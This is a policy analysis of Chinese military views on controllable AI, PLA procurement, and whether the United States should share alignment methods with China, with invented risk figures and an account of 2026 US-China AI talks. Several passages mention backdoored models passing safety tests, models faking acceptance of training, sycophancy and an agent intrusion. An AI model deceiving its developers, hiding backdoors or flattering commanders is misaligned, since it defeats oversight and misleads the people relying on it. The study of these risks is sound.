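Chinese officials also want the Party and state to control what AI does to society. Rules from 2022 make companies register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and developers have to censor their chatbots' political answers.

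Official texts contain less about control by a military operator, which is a separate matter. In 2022, China submitted a position paper to the United Nations that called for safety and control in the use of military AI. But according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, China has not adopted formal principles for its own forces. The Pentagon adopted five such principles in 2020, one of which requires a way to deactivate a system.

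| Who or what is to be controlled | What officials worry about | What progress would tell a rival |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society, by the Party and state | Forbidden ideas and organised opposition | Little about military force |
| A weapon or adviser, by its operator | Accidents, escalation and ignored orders | The system is more usable |
| The supply of technology, by China | Sanctions, hidden flaws and foreign pressure | The system is harder to cut off or sabotage |

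To a Chinese procurement official worried about sanctions, a drone is "controllable" if it runs on Chinese chips and doesn't depend on American ones, whether or not it obeys orders. An American analyst who reads that a Chinese system is now "controllable" therefore can't conclude that it has become more obedient.

### Bresnick's study

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what Chinese defence experts think is holding back military AI. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined a term for AI with one for weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He read the 130 relevant articles in full and recorded the concerns and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of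 the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

These experts hoped that AI would let China overtake the United States, but they had little trust in the systems of the time. They feared that officers would reject advice a machine could not explain, that an enemy could fool a neural network with doctored inputs, and that AI would fail in conditions unlike its training. China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in more than four decades, and the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it.

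One article said armies would have to restrict military AI because of doubts about whether it can be controlled, and other experts warned that losing control of a system could escalate a crisis. Bresnick concludes that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. This is the Chinese version of the argument that alignment makes more of an AI system's capability usable.

The study shows that these worries exist, but not how common they are. Most of the search terms concerned nuclear weapons, deterrence or stability, which probably turned up more articles by cautious authors. But criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so some authors may have played down their doubts. Bresnick allowed for this by treating calls for improvement as admissions of weakness. The articles also end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

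Better alignment would remove only some of the obstacles the experts described, because most of them are problems of competence. The experts complained about poor sensors, slow data links, weak underwater communications and a lack of common technical standards. They also said that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that might arise in a war.

### What PLA writers have said since

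*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), covers a later period. It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with links to the PLA. Much of this writing is about logistics or "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

These articles raise concerns about scarce data, officers who don't understand AI, and enemies who might feed false signals and maps to Chinese systems. But the RAND researchers found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control, both of which had troubled Bresnick's experts. The difference may come from Bresnick's search terms, which picked out people who study deterrence, or officers who plan to use AI every day may think less about losing control of it.

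At least one of the articles does name unreliability as a reason for delay. Tang Xueqin and colleagues, from a PLA logistics university, write that the army cannot yet use AI to optimise its supply work. They blame unreliable algorithms, as well as energy supply and the difficulty of controlling humanoid robots.

The remedies in these journals mostly concern data and users, not the aims of the AI. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model cannot take responsibility for what it does, so the people who use it must understand its limits and agree on who is accountable.

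Articles in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, come closer to discussing alignment. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that a June 2026 article called AI sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" to command decisions. The article blamed developers' training methods and the human feedback they use. A commander who already favours an attack could get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. Alignment researchers in the United States and elsewhere are trying to fix the same fault, and a solution would make Chinese command systems more useful.

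In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) ask whether commanders can let AGI decide when to fire. They write that the deterrent effect will be "greatly diminished" if commanders keep that authority, but that machines will decide whether people live or die if commanders give it up. Both teach at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

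On this reasoning, doubts about whether AGI can be controlled reduce its military value, and removing those doubts would increase it. Rong and Hu write that AI must be "aligned" to human values and remain subject to human control. They also describe the security dilemma, arguing that if AGI gives attackers the advantage, striking first becomes the best defence and war becomes more likely.

The article's translator found no visible follow-up and says later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement. The article therefore shows that a senior Chinese military thinker had considered the problem by January 2025, but not that the PLA had adopted his view.

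### What the PLA is buying

The PLA has been ordering AI without waiting for it to be trustworthy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for tools to predict political unrest, help choose targets, find American ships and submarines, and make deepfakes. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation reported that dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months included requests for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

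The PLA has a particular need for such tools because its officers lack combat experience. The American think tank FPRI (2025) describes AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for this experience. Probasco and colleagues likewise find that the PLA sees decision-support systems, which analyse information and suggest actions, as a way to make up for weak officers.

This evidence counts against the idea that distrust stops the PLA from adopting AI, but it doesn't show that distrust has no effect. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. A cautious army would also run many cheap trials before relying on a new technology. Although the requests show what the PLA wants to try, they don't show what it lets a machine do without supervision.

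Distrust probably affects how much authority commanders give AI more than whether they buy it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system controls 80 drones, each with its own target, and one officer must approve every strike. At 30 seconds per approval, the officer needs 40 minutes. If the PLA trusts the system enough to refer only the 8 hardest cases to the officer, the approvals take 4 minutes, and the same drones can attack before the enemy has time to move. PLA writers hope to gain this kind of speed from AI.

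In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue with American experts, links reliability and authority in a similar way. He wants people to closely supervise nuclear command and lethal targeting, but says some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually operate without constant human control if they are reliable and people can check what they did. He adds that many systems with a human nominally in charge give that person little chance to intervene, and that control must be "demonstrable". A foreign government would find it even harder than the PLA to check whether such control was real.

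### Whether political caution is the real reason

China may insist on controllable AI less because machines are unreliable than because the Communist Party wants to keep firm control of its army. If so, the Party might limit military AI no matter how well it worked, and better alignment would make little difference.

The best evidence on this comes from Jaehwan Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim, a political scientist, ran keyword searches of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026.

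| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, "intelligentised" warfare or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| State that a human commander has the final authority or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the rise in the second row reflects growing interest in the subject. The newspaper has continued to insist on human authority as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, though not much more strongly than before.

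When *PLA Daily* defends the commander's role, it refers to the battlefield and the chain of command far more often than to Party leadership. Lim puts the ratio at well over 20 to 1. This is only weak evidence against the political explanation, because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces, and Lim warns that military arguments there can serve political purposes.

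*PLA Daily* gives two reasons for keeping humans in control. The first is that AI makes errors nobody can explain. The Week (2025) reports a *PLA Daily* article which argued that people should plan and AI should carry out the plans, with commanders making the final decisions to guard against such errors. Better alignment would weaken that objection. The second reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war, which would still apply if the machine were perfectly obedient. The PLA might therefore use better-aligned AI to carry out more of its plans while still requiring a general to approve the attack.

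Domestic politics could also speed up military use of AI. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Lim argues that Xi doesn't fully trust his officers' competence and hopes machines can make up for their shortcomings. A leader in that position might also prefer obedient AI systems to generals who argue with him.

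Xi's motives are uncertain, and Chinese military politics may still hinder the use of AI. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to benefit from decision-support systems. A junior officer who must wait for permission gains little from getting advice in seconds. Political control could therefore slow the use of AI at lower levels while making it more attractive to senior leaders.

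The purges create another problem that alignment cannot solve. Officers who fear for their jobs may exaggerate their units' readiness, and systems that learn from their reports will repeat the exaggeration. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units do this. Lim found well over 100 *PLA Daily* articles on AI and data integrity, but none that connects political pressure on officers with the data their AI will use. No editor could easily print such a criticism of Xi, so the absence of such articles doesn't prove that officers have missed the problem.

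An AI adviser trained on false reports could tell its commander that an unready brigade was ready to invade, even while faithfully trying to help. False reports are less of a problem for targeting systems that rely on cameras, radar and sonar. Better alignment would therefore probably strengthen Chinese weapons more than it would improve the systems that advise Chinese leaders on whether to fight.

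### How each side sees the other's alignment work

If the security argument describes how governments think, Chinese analysts should be writing about American alignment research as a source of military strength. There is very little published evidence that they do. They express fear of American military AI, but not of alignment in particular.

Shi Haiming and colleagues, at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, come closest to describing a rival's obedient AI as a military threat. They write that once a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, has autonomous weapons in wide use, "the threshold for external military action will be lowered". They fear that usable machines will make intervention more tempting, but the passage that Wang and colleagues quote doesn't mention the research that makes machines obey. When Google loosened its limits on military AI, a PLA social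 media account criticised the company and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". The complaint was about what Google would let its AI do, not how well the AI follows instructions.

Some Chinese commentators think American alignment work has little value. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the research institute of the technology company Tencent, calls it "alignment theatre", meant more to calm public anxiety than to reduce risk, and says that in it "capability is exchanged for posture". Anthropic's finding that RLHF improved its larger models is evidence that alignment doesn't always reduce capability. Still, a Chinese official who agreed with Wang would see American alignment research as a handicap. Wang's translator adds that Chinese commentators often treat safety commitments as a way to make money, and that state media did so when discussing OpenAI's agents and Hugging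 Face.

American studies cover Chinese attitudes to control in more detail, but they don't treat Chinese alignment research as a military threat either. Bresnick thinks Chinese experts' doubts are "largely in line with the Department of Defense's own concerns", which contradicts some American claims that China is careless about military AI. The RAND researchers are more worried and describe the PLA's neglect of uncontrolled AI and escalation as possible "blind spots". Probasco and colleagues list surveillance, targeting, deepfakes and fast procurement as dangers to the United States, but not progress in making AI obey.

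Intelligence agencies on both sides may have secretly reached other conclusions. In public, Americans seem more worried that the PLA will neglect control of its AI than that it will achieve it, and the RAND researchers suggest discussing the neglected risks with China. A PLA that learned to prevent attacks nobody ordered would be less likely to start a war by accident, but it would also have less reason to require a human decision before its weapons attack.

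## Whether to share alignment research with a rival

If American researchers shared methods for keeping AI under control, they could help China avoid the accidents RAND worries about. A Chinese drone swarm trained with those methods would be less likely to attack an American ship by mistake, but more likely to sink one if ordered to. The United States faced a milder form of this choice when it told Moscow about its nuclear locks, because the locks did not make the bombs work any better.

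### Fewer accidents, faster deployment

Imbrie and Kania described the trade-off in a 2019 policy brief for CSET. They looked for steps on AI safety and security that the United States could take with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, make each side's policies and capabilities easier for the others to see, and stop a malfunction from escalating into a conflict. They feared that armies would rush untested systems into service to gain an edge. But they warned that cooperation could make machine learning more reliable, and so help competitors field military AI "more quickly and effectively".

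Which effect is larger depends on how much each country cares about reliability when it fields a weapon, a question they left to others. An army that waits for reliable systems will deploy them sooner if a rival shares its alignment research. An army that deploys whatever it has will not deploy much sooner, but it will have fewer accidents and its attacks will succeed more often. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and the PLA's many cheap orders suggest that both armies will start using AI before they fully trust it. But this evidence doesn't show what they would do with a system whose failure could start a war.

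CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI* proposes adding AI safety to the talks the United States already holds with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability. Armed forces tend to assume the worst about each other, and the article suggests that discussing how each side tests its systems might help. Such talks could give a rival some evidence that the other side is being careful without giving it a training method.

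### Which research looks safer to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four areas of AI safety work against four risks that a state runs when it cooperates with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the state. It might expose secrets, such as weak points in the state's computer networks. And it might give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

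| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or computers) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written rules and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
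| Evaluations (tests of what models can do and how safe they are) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is relatively safe to work on with a rival because it only confirms or refutes a claim that one side has already made. Checking that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out what data it used. The two sides can also agree beforehand how much a check will reveal. Members of the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let one another fly over their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may still learn about its hardware and security systems, and a partner that helps write verification software may build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying people to find its flaws.

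Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a shared definition of an AI incident, with rules on who should report what to whom. A government may still try to shape a standard to favour its own companies.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A rival could use computers meant for safety experiments to train a more dangerous model.

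Sharing evaluations is risky because the techniques involved can help a rival draw out abilities its models already have. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so also work outside the test. For example, telling a language model to think step by step improves its answers on many tasks, and the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include the phrase. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also reveal secrets about those subjects, though a test for bias seldom would.

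The ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to weigh the risks against the benefits of working together. The four areas they rate also leave out training methods, which are the hardest case. The paper names RLHF, for example, as a safety technique that improves a model's performance.

The ratings may also understate how much safety work helps an army. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that such work can make a system more suitable for deployment, but their ratings mostly concern whether it makes a system more capable. For instance, they see less risk in cooperating on tests of the software that monitors and restrains AI agents than on tests of the models. Yet OpenAI apparently needed stronger safeguards before it could sell GPT-6.2 Astra. Reliable monitoring could likewise let an army use agents that it would otherwise not use.

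### An obedience method, a deception test and a verification tool

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to give China a method for training AI to obey, a test that detects when a model is deceiving its developers, or a tool for verifying an arms control agreement.

The training method would prevent the most accidents, but it would also help the PLA most directly, because it would work for any order, including an order to attack American forces.

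Chinese developers could use the deception test to detect when a model was only pretending to accept its training, and then hold that model back. The test would not make the model obey, but developers could use the results to train a better one. Guest and colleagues list honesty research among the work that may reduce large-scale risks more than it increases usefulness. They add that some of it would also be very useful because it makes everyday answers more accurate.

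A poor test could create what Guest and colleagues call a false sense of security, in which people skip precautions because they wrongly believe a system is safe. Models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger have already passed standard safety tests. A rival that knows how a test works might also be able to build a model that passes it while hiding a flaw. That would worry American officials, who already suspect that Chinese models have hidden faults.

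The verification tool might show each side that the other's data centres had used no more computing power than a treaty allowed. It would not make Chinese AI more obedient or more capable, and it would be useful only if there were an agreement to check. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

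Some invented figures show how much the three differ. As in the first example of *a*, *u* and *r*, an unordered attack does the same damage as a successful ordered one.

| What the United States shares | Yearly chance of an unordered Chinese attack | Chance that an ordered attack succeeds | Sharing harms the United States if the yearly chance of an ordered attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 60% | – |
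| Obedience method | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Deception test | 3% | 65% | 40% |
| Verification tool | 5% | 60% | No direct effect |

The obedience method lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points but makes an ordered attack 30 points more likely to succeed, so the threshold is 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or 10%. The deception test prevents fewer accidents but adds so little to the success of ordered attacks that the United States could share it with a government it trusted much less. The test's threshold would fall if generals became more willing to send a model into action after seeing it pass.

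### Publish, share selectively or keep private

Researchers have mostly published their alignment methods. OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail how they used RLHF, and anyone in China could read the papers. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and some of that work is on safety.

People who favour openness argue that outsiders can build on published work and find mistakes in it. Some of them, writing on AI safety forums, expect better control over AI to do more good than harm, even though it would help dictators.

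Guest and colleagues propose an exception for "dual-use" findings, which reduce large-scale risks but also speed up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Decision-makers could consider sharing these only with people building safeguards for powerful AI. In 2023 the British government's AI safety institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, both showed some interest in passing on such information. But Guest and colleagues say selective sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific openness and makes findings harder to check.

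Their proposal fits rival states less well. A researcher at a Chinese safety institute could not guarantee that the PLA would never see a finding, and an American researcher could not guarantee the same of the Pentagon. Between rivals, it makes more sense to decide what to share based on the kind of research, as Bucknall and colleagues do, than on who will receive it.

Other writers on the forums would withhold much more. They point out that many people in the field already see a strategic reason to keep capabilities research private, and they think the same may apply to control research, which could help whoever is most determined to dominate others. They also argue that controllable AI attracts investment and so brings more dangerous systems sooner.

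Some evidence supports the point about investment. Guest and colleagues note that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, which may have made customers more willing to pay for it and given OpenAI more money to train later models. Research into how models work has also occasionally improved them directly. One group wrote that such research had inspired its method for helping models handle longer texts. But Guest and colleagues doubt that these side effects are large, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

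Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. The results of alignment training are in a model's weights, so a rival that stole the weights would get an obedient model without learning the method. It could also get one legally from any developer that publishes its models' weights.

### What secrecy would prevent

Chinese companies have their own reasons to make AI obedient, whether or not American researchers publish their methods. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, and Guest and colleagues expect developers to work hard on obedience without public support. Keeping an obedience method secret might therefore delay the PLA only until a Chinese company found a similar one.

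Companies have less reason to work on large-scale risks. Guest and colleagues explain that a company in close competition may be unable to take on such work, and that usefulness is easier to measure than danger. They therefore argue that governments and charities should concentrate on research that companies neglect. The same pressures make a Chinese developer less likely to produce a good deception test by itself. A rival may therefore most need foreign help with the research that would add least to its usable force.

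Evidence that AI can fail may be even safer to share. Researchers sometimes deliberately build models with a particular fault to study it. Showing that such a model can deceive its makers would give a Chinese general a reason for caution. Guest and colleagues suggest telling military decision-makers about real weaknesses in AI that might make them reluctant to use it. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face already gives this kind of information to anyone who reads it.

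Even so, sharing research on rare failures carries some risk, because it could make limited strikes more practical.

The main argument against keeping alignment methods secret is that a rival's uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, including the state that withheld them. The strength of this argument depends on what the rival would do without the methods.

Suppose that China would have a 30% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one without American methods, and a 5% chance with them. Loss of control would cost the United States 100 units, and a superintelligence that obeyed Beijing would cost it *H* units. If China will build the system either way, the expected cost to the United States is

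- 30 + 0.7*H* if it keeps its methods secret
- 5 + 0.95*H* if it shares them.

Sharing is better whenever *H* is below 100, so the United States should share unless it thinks a superintelligence that obeys Beijing would be at least as bad as one that obeys nobody.

The case for secrecy is stronger if it might make China wait. If China would certainly build the AI with the methods but has a 50% chance of holding back without them, the expected loss from secrecy is halved to 15 + 0.35*H*. Sharing is then better only if *H* is below about 17.

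Secrecy therefore makes most sense against a government that is cautious enough to wait but hostile enough to do great harm once it has control. But the forum writers worry most about people determined to gain power, who may be the least willing to wait. Keeping the research from them could leave the United States facing an uncontrolled system.

The calculation applies to alignment methods that would work on a superintelligence, and nobody has shown that today's methods would. Accidents with present systems, such as drones and hacking agents, are likely to do less damage, so the danger to everyone is a weaker reason to help a rival.

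### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials took the same view of the United States, both sides had reason to attend but say little.

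American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations, in exchanges that the Chinese account described as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

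The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest public description of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of AI. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

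Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its summary, China promised in general terms to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

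Xi also called publicly that week for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump publicly opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules (The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*).

The pledge on military operations limits how armies use AI but doesn't require either side to help the other control it. The pledge is also vague, because Bessent did not define a "major" operation or explain what counts as being involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

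The incident channel could be more useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network by accident, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing concluded that the United States had ordered an attack. But Washington would first have to hear about the intrusion from the company, and OpenAI took three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. On 19 November the two governments still had to settle the channel's details, according to Veja. They would need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest to work on together.

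Bessent did not list alignment research among the subjects or mention it when he described the Shenzhen agreement. The exchange on human command could include technical methods of control, but his public explanation concerned who approves a military operation. It is unclear whether officials had held a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

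The American administration is unlikely to give Chinese developers a training method that makes their models more useful, because it is trying to slow them down. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne).

The exchange on testing comes closest to alignment research, and it could be the most sensitive item on Bessent's list. American officials could describe which dangers they test for and how they decide whether a model is safe to release, and still reveal little. If they also explained how to get a model's best performance in a hacking test, Chinese developers could use the same techniques to make their own models better at hacking.
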